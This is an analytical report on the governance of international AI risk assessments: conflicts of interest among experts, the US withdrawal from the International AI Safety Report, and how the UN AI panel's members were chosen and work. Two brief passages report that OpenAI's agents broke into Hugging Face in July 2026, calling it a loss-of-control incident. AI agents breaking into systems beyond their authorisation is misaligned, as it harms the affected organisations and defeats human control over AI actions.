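Many scientists also reached their views without a donor's help. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might take control, half a century before either donor began giving. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the two full editions, worked at Google for a decade, which gave him a financial interest in denying the danger, and left in 2023 to speak freely about it. Bengio's case is less clear, because Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to the institute now called Mila for safety research in 2017, and he began to warn publicly of catastrophe only in 2023. But six years is a long time for a grant to take effect, and he has attributed his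 change of mind to ChatGPT, which alarmed many researchers who had no such grant.

No one has tested whether the funding tilted the panels towards catastrophic risk. Medical researchers could compare the results of thousands of trials by sponsor, but there is only one Safety Report to examine, and its list of contributors does not show who wrote which section. The donors probably did increase the number of people who study catastrophic risk. Whether they increased it too much depends on how dangerous AI is, which the panels exist to assess. Since the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, it has been difficult to call loss of control science fiction, and the UN Panel judged the incident worth a brief without needing donors to persuade it.

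### The complaint that panels say too little

Some people believe that the panels understate catastrophic risk. Ressa's description of the *Preliminary Report* as "the floor of our concern" implies that some members would have gone further than the text. If 40 people must broadly agree, a few sceptics can more easily soften a warning about something that has never happened than a finding about deepfakes, which have left victims and court records. This is plausible, since the climate panel underestimated changes more often than it exaggerated them.

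The UN Panel's mandate also excludes some of the most likely routes to a catastrophe. It is limited to non-military matters, which rules out autonomous weapons, and the panel interpreted this limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

Ressa's remark alone is weak evidence, since a co-chair who wants governments to act has reason to suggest that things are worse than the text says. Outsiders cannot check her remark because the panel has not published its drafts or its members' objections. The report instead records "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". Tucker and colleagues also criticised this way of obscuring disagreement, and asked the panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each. That would be equally useful to people who think the warnings are overstated and people who think they are understated.

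### Whether conviction is a conflict of interest

The dispute about funding raises the question of whether a strongly held belief should count as an interest, and conflict-of-interest rules disagree on this. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, who study commercial influence on health research, argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that it should not. They wrote that everyone has beliefs, training and personal experience, and that nobody can sell these or hand them to someone else for the length of a meeting. If conflict-of-interest rules cover them, every expert has a conflict, and financial interests, which organisers can remove, become hard to pick out. Such rules also give companies a way to disqualify their critics. Bero and Grundy preferred to deal with beliefs in other ways, such as panels with a range of views and transparent methods.

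Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth replied in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018). They argued that ambition, loyalty and ideology can distort judgement as badly as money can, and that financial and non-financial interests are often hard to separate. A scientist whose career rests on a theory may lose reputation, grants and students if it fails. They wanted organisers to weigh an interest's strength and its relevance to the decision, as they already do with financial interests, rather than ban everyone with an opinion.

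Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument about beliefs themselves. A rule that excluded people convinced that AI could be catastrophic would also have to exclude people convinced that it could not. But their critics are right that people's convictions are usually tied to their careers. Bengio's belief that AI may escape human control is a bias in the ordinary sense. His leadership of LawZero, which raises money to prevent that, is more than a bias, whether or not he personally earns anything from it. Under WHO's guidelines, that role would probably count as an interest to manage, because LawZero has a fixed position on a question under assessment.

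The same standard would apply to a critic who runs an institute on algorithmic bias and wants more pages on the subject. Disclosing grants to people and their institutions would cover both cases. Excluding either person would be excessive, though a chair with the final say over wording needs a stronger safeguard than one writer among 33. Bengio could let a senior adviser who has no stake in LawZero or its donors make the final decisions on the sections about loss of control.

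## Changes of government priorities and the Safety Report, 2025 and 2026

The American and British governments did more than any others to set up public bodies for testing advanced AI, and both changed priorities in early 2025. Donald Trump returned to the presidency that January. In Britain, the Labour government elected in July 2024 increasingly described AI as a source of economic growth. The Safety Report depends on a promise that governments made at one summit, and most of the leaders who made it were either leaving office or becoming less interested.

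### The American position before 2025

Under President Joe Biden the United States supported international work on AI safety. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Days later Vice-President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the Bletchley summit, announced an American AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In November 2024 the department hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, with members from nine countries and the EU.

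The Commerce Department also supplied the American member of the Expert Advisory Panel, an official named Saif Khan. Work on the first full edition ended a month after Trump's election. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* came out nine days later and still listed Khan. So the Biden administration backed the first full edition, and the Trump administration had little time to object even if it wanted to.

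### The Paris summit

Ministers and company executives met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that Vice-President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Vance also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript The Spectator published as *Read*.

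Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain did not, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The US government declined to give its reasons. The closest it came to an explanation was Vance's warning in the same speech against an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation.

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson explained the refusal by saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied any link with the American decision. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word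 for word to a member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Britain may also have wanted to avoid annoying the new administration in Washington, but there is no direct evidence of that. Its stated complaint was that the declaration said too little about security, which the Safety Report covers at length.

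A commentary in The Straits Times blames American pressure for pushing talk of AI risk into side meetings. That pressure can only be part of the explanation, because the same commentary says the French hosts did most to set the overall tone, and they had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before Trump's election. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a similar shift in the G7 group of rich democracies from concern about safety to messages about prosperity.

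### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

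The American change came in June 2025, for reasons more hostile to the institute's past. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The center was also to resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But Lutnick kept it working on cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the government still treated advanced models as potentially dangerous.

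In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as its coordinator. The members said the new name better described their work, which is mostly comparing and improving ways to test models. That is fair, though the old name had also become awkward after two leading members dropped "safety" from their own names.

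The Safety Report kept its own name, but its secretariat now worked in an institute whose minister had publicly ruled out a focus on bias. The report's first full edition had included a section on that subject.

### What the United States declined to do

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 without American support. Several news reports described this as a refusal to back or sign the report. Governments do not vote on the Safety Report, and neither full edition carries their signatures, so that description can suggest a more formal act than the process allows. Both editions say that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A press release from the office of the report's chair called the 2026 edition "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of nominees. In practice, a government backs the report by allowing its nominee's seat to be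 listed on that panel.

The Trump administration had taken part at first. Between January and July 2025, the American seat passed from Khan to Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, according to the July list of members for the *International AI Safety Report*. When a journalist asked about the missing name in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but had declined to sign the final version. He gave no reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

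The United States is no longer on the panel, but readers of the 2026 edition would notice this only by comparing its list of members with the January 2025 list. The 2025 edition gave the number of countries as 30. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate because the panel includes 29 countries and three organisations. Bengio's website is clearer and gives the number of countries as 29.

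Americans continued to contribute as individuals. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for 2026, of whom nine worked at American universities and one at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Nine of the 24 senior advisers were also at American institutions. American companies again reviewed the draft, joined by OpenAI, which had not reviewed the first full edition.

It is unclear whether American officials disliked this report or were leaving international bodies in general. More evidence supports the second explanation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In January 2026 Trump ordered the withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the climate panel, and in February the US voted against the members of the UN Panel. But a general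 retreat doesn't fully explain why officials stayed long enough to comment on drafts and then left at the end. They may have seen something they disliked, or the policy may have changed during the writing. Later in February, the United States also signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, whose commitments were voluntary.

If the United States did object to the content, the writers deserve credit for publishing without the concessions that would have kept its name on the list. They may still have accepted some American comments in earlier rounds, since nobody outside the process knows what the US asked for then or how much of it they accepted.

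### American policy since then

The administration has since become more interested in the dangers of advanced AI, but it has dealt with them at home or directly with China. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that the White House was not releasing the framework to the public. In September, President Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the start of a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The two countries had been moving apart over the summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

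As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 the administration had not reversed its decision on the Safety Report or named anyone to advise on the next edition. Its dialogue with Beijing is no substitute for a shared assessment, because two governments can negotiate about a risk while each relies on its own classified view of the evidence, and the other 28 countries on the panel would not see either view.

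### What survived and what changed

The two full editions are similar enough to compare directly.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio | Bengio |
| Secretariat | British institute and Mila | British institute and Mila |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 29, without the United States |
| Writers at American universities | 12 of 30 | 9 of 33 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24, of whom 23 had advised on the previous edition |
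| Companies reviewing the draft | 14 | 18 |
| Ministers' forewords | Britain and France | Britain and India |
| Bias, environment, privacy and copyright | Included | Left out |
| Updates since the previous full report | None | Two |

Politics clearly explains the loss of the American seat, but probably not the smaller number of writers at American universities. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had worked on the previous edition, so turnover was high everywhere, and no public evidence suggests that an American scientist refused an invitation or that a university discouraged anyone from accepting one.

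The pace of AI development also helps explain the new format. The team published short "key updates" in October and November 2025, the first on what models could do and the second on managing the risks. Bengio said in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that capabilities were evolving rapidly and that collective understanding had to keep up. Writing about the same update, the team argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The first full edition supports this view, since Bengio had needed to add a late note on OpenAI's o3 model to bring it up to date.

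The narrower scope is harder to explain. Bengio justified it partly by pointing to the UN Panel, but the General Assembly created that panel only in August 2025, after he and his colleagues had done their planning between February and July. His account could still be true, because governments had agreed in September 2024 to set up such a body, and anyone planning a report would have known it was coming.

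The political explanation also fits some of the facts. The British institute dropped its focus on bias in the month the planning began. Copyright was an awkward subject for British ministers that year because musicians and authors were fighting plans to let AI companies train on their work. In July the White House told American standards officials to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from their guidance on AI risk. However, the 2026 edition kept a section on influence and manipulation, which someone trying to please Washington might have cut. The narrower report also failed to keep American support, if that was anyone's aim. The cuts overlapped with what the two governments wanted, but the evidence doesn't show that either government requested them.

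Ministers also changed how they presented the report. In the 2025 foreword, Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". A year later Kanishka Narayan, writing for Britain, used the word "safety" only when giving the report's title, but the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities". The scientists' chapters on loss of control and biological misuse did not become milder.

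The summits now give safety less attention than Bletchley did, which affects who pays attention to the report more than what it contains. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, while France chose "action" and India chose "impact". Before the New Delhi meeting, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but that such events help governments coordinate informally.

### What protected the report

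An American exit could not stop the Safety Report, because Bengio did not need any government's consent to choose his writers or finalize the text. Unlike American climate scientists, researchers at Stanford and Princeton did not have to work around the US government to take part, and one country's departure removed only that country's comments.

The informal structure also helped. Bengio had no treaty partners to reconvene or membership fees to replace, and a US administration that wanted to leave could only take the country's name off a list.

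Luck also played a part, because the government that lost interest in the project was not the one that housed its staff. If the secretariat had been in the Commerce Department, Lutnick's reorganisation of June 2025 could have ended it while the second edition was being planned. Britain made a milder change. It replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and kept both the institute and the secretariat, perhaps because the report gave it a leading role in a field where it has few large companies. A British government that no longer valued that role could withdraw as easily as the Americans did, and its withdrawal would affect the project far more.

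### Where it remains exposed

No treaty obliges any country to support another edition of the Safety Report. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit, and the American administration that took part have both left office. As far as the public record shows, no government has guaranteed the report a fixed multi-year budget. Britain's interim agreement to run the secretariat has been in place since early 2025, and there is no sign yet of a permanent home.

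Personal continuity is also a weakness, because Bengio is the only chair the report has had. Twenty-three of 24 senior advisers returned in 2026, which helped the report keep its standards through a difficult year. Many of them presumably agreed because he asked, and they might not do the same for a successor chosen by ministers.

The American absence could do more harm over time than it did in February 2026. If the US government tests the most advanced models and keeps its methods secret, the writers will have less published evidence to summarise, even if no one interferes with their drafts. Companies publish some of their own results, but they have the most to lose from unfavourable ones, so the government's findings would be a useful check.

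The United States is also the country whose laws apply most directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A report that American officials no longer help review is less likely to answer their questions, and they can more easily dismiss a panel on which China has a seat and the United States does not. Bengio has said that the report is better off with as much international agreement behind it as possible. Britain is the only other country of the 30 whose departure would matter as much.

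### What the next hosts have promised

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Both countries had nominees on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition.

The Swiss plans are more detailed. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: using AI for prosperity and ensuring its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the summit's scientific direction. Her experience leading an international scientific institution that many governments fund jointly could help the Safety Report look for a permanent home, but the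 announcement does not mention the report. The Swiss government has secured money for the summit from its existing budget and from third parties, but has not promised any of it to the report's scientists.

Digital Watch's *Welcome address* summarises a speech in which a Swiss representative praised the Safety Report as a shared evidence base that helps separate substance from hype. The Emirates have said less publicly about what they want from 2028, and have made no known commitment to the report either.

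The writers will have to finish the next edition by the spring of 2027 if it is to come out before the Geneva summit, as earlier editions did before their summits. For now, they would be relying on the British secretariat to help them finish on time.

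## How the UN panel's members were chosen, 2024 to February 2026

No government has as much influence over the UN Panel as Britain has over the Safety Report. In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology, but they left its design for later. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on that design from January to August 2025. Much of the argument was about who would choose the scientists.

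### What the two sides wanted

Developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of 134 countries that Oweke represented. In February 2025, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) asked for a structure like the IPCC's. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists nominated through a process like the IPCC's would do the writing. Oweke later described the bloc's aim as a "tenuous link" between governments and the panel. The bloc's opening position called for a much stronger link, because governments run the IPCC through its plenary and bureau.

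The two lead diplomats summarised the first consultations on 28 February in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They suggested open nominations under a selection committee. Two weeks later the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee as unnecessary, since states would elect the bureau. It argued that the panel needed separate tiers for governments and scientists to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

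Richer countries did not want such a tier. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August, the EU's representative said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The first full draft, of 19 March, proposed two committees. The International Chamber of Commerce's response reproduces the draft clause by clause (ICC, 2025). The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to one committee, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to the other, with equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups. All 60 would serve in a personal capacity. The experts would oversee everything the panel published, and the Secretary-General would choose their two chairs, so the elected advisers could contribute but not make decisions. The chamber,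 which represents businesses, welcomed the small expert committee and asked that it include scientists from companies.

### The Oxford proposal

In May 2025, three researchers linked to Oxford University proposed a different pair of bodies in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). An advisory council of 40 governments, which the Assembly would elect for three-year terms, would replace the 40 advisers. The second body would be a committee of 15 to 20 experts, whom the Secretary-General would propose and the council would approve.

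The experts would draft the annual report. Any government on the council could then add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council could change the wording. If the council could not reach consensus on the final report, approval would also need a two-thirds majority. If all 40 governments voted, 27 could rewrite a sentence against the experts' wishes, and 14 could block the report.

Morse and colleagues argued that countries would publicise and use a report they had supported. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, where elected boards of governments oversee technical work. They also wanted to avoid the IPCC's consensus rule, which lets one country hold up a summary. Their voting rule would have prevented that, but it would also have let governments add a claim that the scientists had rejected. The footnotes would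 have served the same purpose with less harm, because readers could see who objected and to what.

It is hard to see richer countries accepting the plan. The G77 includes slightly more than two-thirds of the Assembly's members, so on a council that mirrored the Assembly, it might have had the votes to amend the text alone. (Its members would have had to agree first, and China's interests in AI differ a good deal from those of the poorest countries.)

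Morse and colleagues were stricter about the experts. They would have excluded anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or earned significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could have applied. Up to three people with industry ties could have joined each working group below the committee. The Assembly eventually did the opposite on both points, giving governments no power over the text and letting people with government and company jobs become members.

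### From an appointment committee to a single list

The next draft, of 15 May, gave governments much of what the G77 had asked for. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project, describes a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss and give input on the panel's work. A separate committee of 20 would appoint the panel's 40 members. States would nominate ten of the committee's members and the plenary would elect them, while the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten.

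Three weeks later, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. Under this revision, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint, giving "due consideration" to nominations from states and others.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, called the new appointment process "more state-centric" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). This is only partly right, because the whole Assembly would now make the appointments, but states had lost their plenary and their half of the appointment committee. The group also reported that the G77 could not support the draft, which suggests that developing countries did not think they had gained from the change.

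| Text, 2025 | Who would choose the experts | Governments' part |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations under a selection committee | Not specified |
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General | Nominate experts; elect 40 advisers |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 | Elect half the committee; discuss the panel's work in a plenary |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends, the Assembly appoints | "Due consideration" for nominations from states and others |
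| Third revision, 24 June | Same | Same |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | No mention of states' nominations |
| Final resolution, 26 August | Same | "Due consideration" for states' nominations only |

The rules on interests also changed several times. The March draft required candidates to disclose anything that might affect their impartiality, but a June revision only encouraged them to do so. The third revision, published on 24 June, made disclosure compulsory again but dropped a reference to "perceived" conflicts. It also limited the panel to two members per nationality. The fourth revision replaced the nationality limit with a limit of two members from the same employer or institution, and deleted the clause on nominations.

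Negotiators restored that clause in the last six weeks of the talks. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a repost of the UN's page on the talks, lists a fifth revision on 1 August, and the Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August. The final clause mentions only nominations from states, whereas the June drafts also mentioned other nominations. On the day of adoption, the G77 listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the points it had emphasised in the talks. The clause gave the G77 much less than the plenary it had first asked for.

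### What the resolution settled

The UN General Assembly kept the later drafts' provisions for 40 seats, three-year terms, service in a personal capacity and compulsory disclosure. It adopted both limits, so no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. It also let the members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Assembly kept only one part of the plenary, which lets governments question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year.

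The resolution does not cover who checks the disclosures, what happens to a candidate who has a conflict, or how to remove a member. The March draft would have let experts serve a second term, but the final text does not mention reappointment. It also contains no rules of procedure, which a plenary of governments writes at the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency", which left the panel's leaders to work out the rules themselves. This gave the scientists more freedom than either side had planned.

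Governments in the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when they review the Global Digital Compact, which they plan to do in 2027. They could rewrite the rules or abolish the panel well before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required applicants to fill in a form in English and email a short CV. Experts nominated by a government also had to apply themselves. The post is unpaid, which favours people whose employers will give them time for it.

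Some governments added their own screening step. In Algeria, a notice on the website of the University of Jijel (2025) asked each regional group of universities for at least seven applications by 20 October. The higher education ministry would validate these before anyone applied to the UN. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* (2025) calls this a "national validation step". By contrast, Portugal's science foundation, FCT, simply told researchers where to send the form, in its *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

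The UN did not ask for validation, and an Algerian researcher could in principle have ignored the ministry, but one employed by a public university might hesitate. The notices do not show whether the ministry rejected anyone, and no Algerian reached the final list.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the selection followed an "independent review" by two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, and by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The reviewers were not independent of the UN, though they may well have been independent of the applicants. The digital technology office is part of Guterres's administration, and all three bodies now supply staff to the panel's secretariat.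 UN officials did the most important screening of applicants, although governments had tried to limit the UN to an administrative role in the panel.

As far as the public record shows, the UN has not published a shortlist, the reviewers' assessments or the names of the candidates whom states nominated, so outsiders cannot check how the members were chosen.

Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). The 19 women and 21 men were of 37 nationalities, with two each from China, Germany and the United States (IISD, 2026). According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Guterres said they would serve independently "of any government, company or institution". Eight of them held company posts and several others worked for the state, so he was describing the capacity in which they would serve rather than their employment.

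### What "due consideration" could mean

On the weakest reading of the phrase, UN officials had to look at states' nominations but could then ignore them. On a stronger reading, a nomination would decide between candidates of similar quality. On the strongest, a qualified nominee would get a place unless there was a good reason to refuse.

The wording favours one of the weaker readings. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General chooses people on the basis of expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender, and the clause on nominations comes after these criteria. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise says in its *FAQ* that officials assessed every candidate on expertise first and considered states' nominations, along with the other criteria, when they identified the 40 members. Nominations therefore seem to work as a tiebreaker, which can still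 affect many of the choices when 2,600 people apply, because hundreds of them may be good enough.

The UN could largely settle the question by publishing how many applicants had a state's nomination and how many of those it chose. If it chose these nominees no more often than other applicants of similar standing, the clause made little difference.

### Members who work for the state

None of the biographies on the United Nations list of members shows a current job in a ministry or embassy. Most of the national representatives who advised on the Safety Report in July 2025 worked for the state, so by this measure the UN Panel has much weaker ties to governments.

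Four of the 40 members work for state bodies or state-owned companies. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government helped found. Leslie Teo works for AI Singapore, a national research programme, and Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. Haitao Song might be a fifth, because Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists him at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute as well as at a university. The count excludes professors at public universities, who would make it far higher, but most of them are freer than agency staff to disagree with a minister.

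Some members have ties beyond a salary. Yutaka Matsuo is a professor in Tokyo and chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The UN would have had to replace about 11 of the 40 members if it had adopted the Oxford rule against current government and company employees.

At least 11 members have their main post outside the country they are listed under. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, teaches in Canada. Five of the 11 work in the United States. Together with the two American members, they give American institutions seven people on the panel, despite the limit of two per nationality. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most that the separate limit on affiliations allowed.

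This mixture weakens the idea that members represent their countries, although governments and newspapers often talk as if they do. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, for example, ran the headline *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat*. The headline referred to Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physics professor.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly would probably have appointed the 40 without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. It appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

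The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the Associated Press. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

The complaint about the mandate had little to do with the panel's 40 members, and it came late. The same administration had let the resolution pass without a vote in August, at a meeting where it demanded a vote on another text. The panel also cannot regulate, so countries cede no authority to it. As for authoritarian influence, China has two members, the same number as the United States, and neither country can veto a finding. The objection that the selection was secretive is fairer, because the UN had published its criteria but not how it applied them.

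Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports no reply from Russia.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, but it was right about Neznamov's job, as his official biography confirms. The complaint does not show that he would follow instructions from Moscow. It also applies, less strongly, to every member with a state employer, but Ukraine named only him. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39.

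At the meeting, China asked the new members to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise, a "core issue". Britain urged them to agree among themselves how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The G77 backed the Secretary-General's list and regretted the vote.

### Where states had most power

At the IPCC, governments nominate most candidates and elect the bureau that picks the authors. The UN Panel's open call let people apply without a government's nomination, except in countries that added a step like Algeria's. The UN also picked only one applicant in 65, compared with about one nominee in four at the IPCC, so a government that nominated a few people could expect little from doing so. But a government whose candidate was chosen gained more, because each UN member is one of 40 instead of one of several hundred.

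The Assembly's vote gave states their greatest formal power in the selection. A majority could have rejected the list, a power governments do not have over the IPCC's authors, but no state could add or remove a name. The vote may have had more effect before it took place, because Guterres needed a list that most governments would accept. That gave him a reason to include nationals of the big powers and to avoid people whom many states would oppose. There is no public evidence that he bargained over names, and the requirement for geographical balance would have produced a similar spread of countries.

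Guterres and his officials made the most consequential choice when they decided which 40 of the 2,600 candidates to put forward. A single government's best chance to influence the selection was to nominate someone and argue for that person privately. Outsiders cannot measure how well that worked while the nominations remain secret.

Nobody has shown that a member's nationality or employer changed anything the panel wrote, though outsiders could hardly tell without seeing its drafts. A government that wanted to influence a member could probably do so more easily through the member's employer than through their nationality. For example, Australia's government funds the agency that pays Lu, while Iran's government has no say over Heidari's job in Pittsburgh.

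## The UN panel's safeguards in practice, March to December 2026

The General Assembly expected a first report from the UN Panel's 40 members within five months of appointing them, but gave them no rules of procedure. Britain listed trust in the panel's independence and rigour among the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy at the appointment debate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members first met on 3 March and had to decide for themselves how to draft the report, handle disagreements and deal with members' ties to their employers.

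As far as the public record shows, the panel has published neither a rulebook nor a conflict-of-interest policy. Most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from the briefing that Bengio and Ressa gave the Assembly on 19 June. The UN's machine transcript of the briefing has some obvious errors, such as a delegate appearing to congratulate 42 members.

### How the members work

According to the UN transcript, Bengio told the delegates that each of the seven working groups had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the group on schedule and circulated drafts but had no more say than other members. The whole panel met online every week. After their retreat in Madrid in April, the members added an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

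The members agreed unanimously that all of them could read every group's drafts and attend every group's meetings. This makes it hard for a few people to slip something into the text unnoticed. But it also lets the eight members with company posts follow everything the panel writes, including passages about their employers and their employers' rivals. If even one of them were indiscreet, a company could learn of a finding before it was published.

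The editorial group probably had more influence than its modest description suggests. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. With so little time, whoever settles the wording in the last days can decide a good deal of what the report says. Any member could attend the group's meetings, but the co-chairs did not tell the Assembly who had volunteered for the group.

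### What members disclose, and to whom

The EU asked the most pointed questions on 19 June. Its representative asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to "major tech companies, AI labs, or national research institutes", and how it keeps those organisations out of its internal discussions.

Ressa replied that interest was different from interference. Governments and companies were watching the panel closely, which she thought healthy. She said the members' safeguards against interference were disclosures that were "ongoing, not one time", confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and "strict limits on who can access our meetings and our documents".

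Members must disclose "all financial, professional, or personal interests" that could create a conflict, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. They also have the legal status of UN experts on mission, which the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. In that role, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations *Preliminary Report*.

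Neither Ressa nor the *FAQ* explained who reads the disclosures or what happens when one reveals a problem. Ressa said that members bring up concerns about undue influence and are "very transparent about it among the panel". The check therefore seems to consist largely of members questioning one another. That can work, since experts in a small field often know one another's ties. It is also awkward, because people do not like to accuse their friends, and Ressa told the same meeting that the members had started as strangers and were coming out as friends.

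The missing details matter because the *Preliminary Report* discusses products made by several members' employers. It praises AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, from Google DeepMind, where Joëlle Barral works. It also calls the Llama models made by Meta, Maximilian Nickel's employer, "powerful". In a passage on open models, it mentions GigaChat, which belongs to Andrei Neznamov's employer, Sberbank, and cites a post by Sberbank's developers as the source.

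None of these mentions is improper in itself. Almost any survey of the field would include AlphaFold and Llama. GigaChat is a less obvious choice, but it appears in a list of models from several parts of the world, and nothing shows that Neznamov proposed it. But readers cannot find out whether he, Barral or Nickel stepped aside while the others discussed those passages, though one sentence on recusals would have been enough to tell them.

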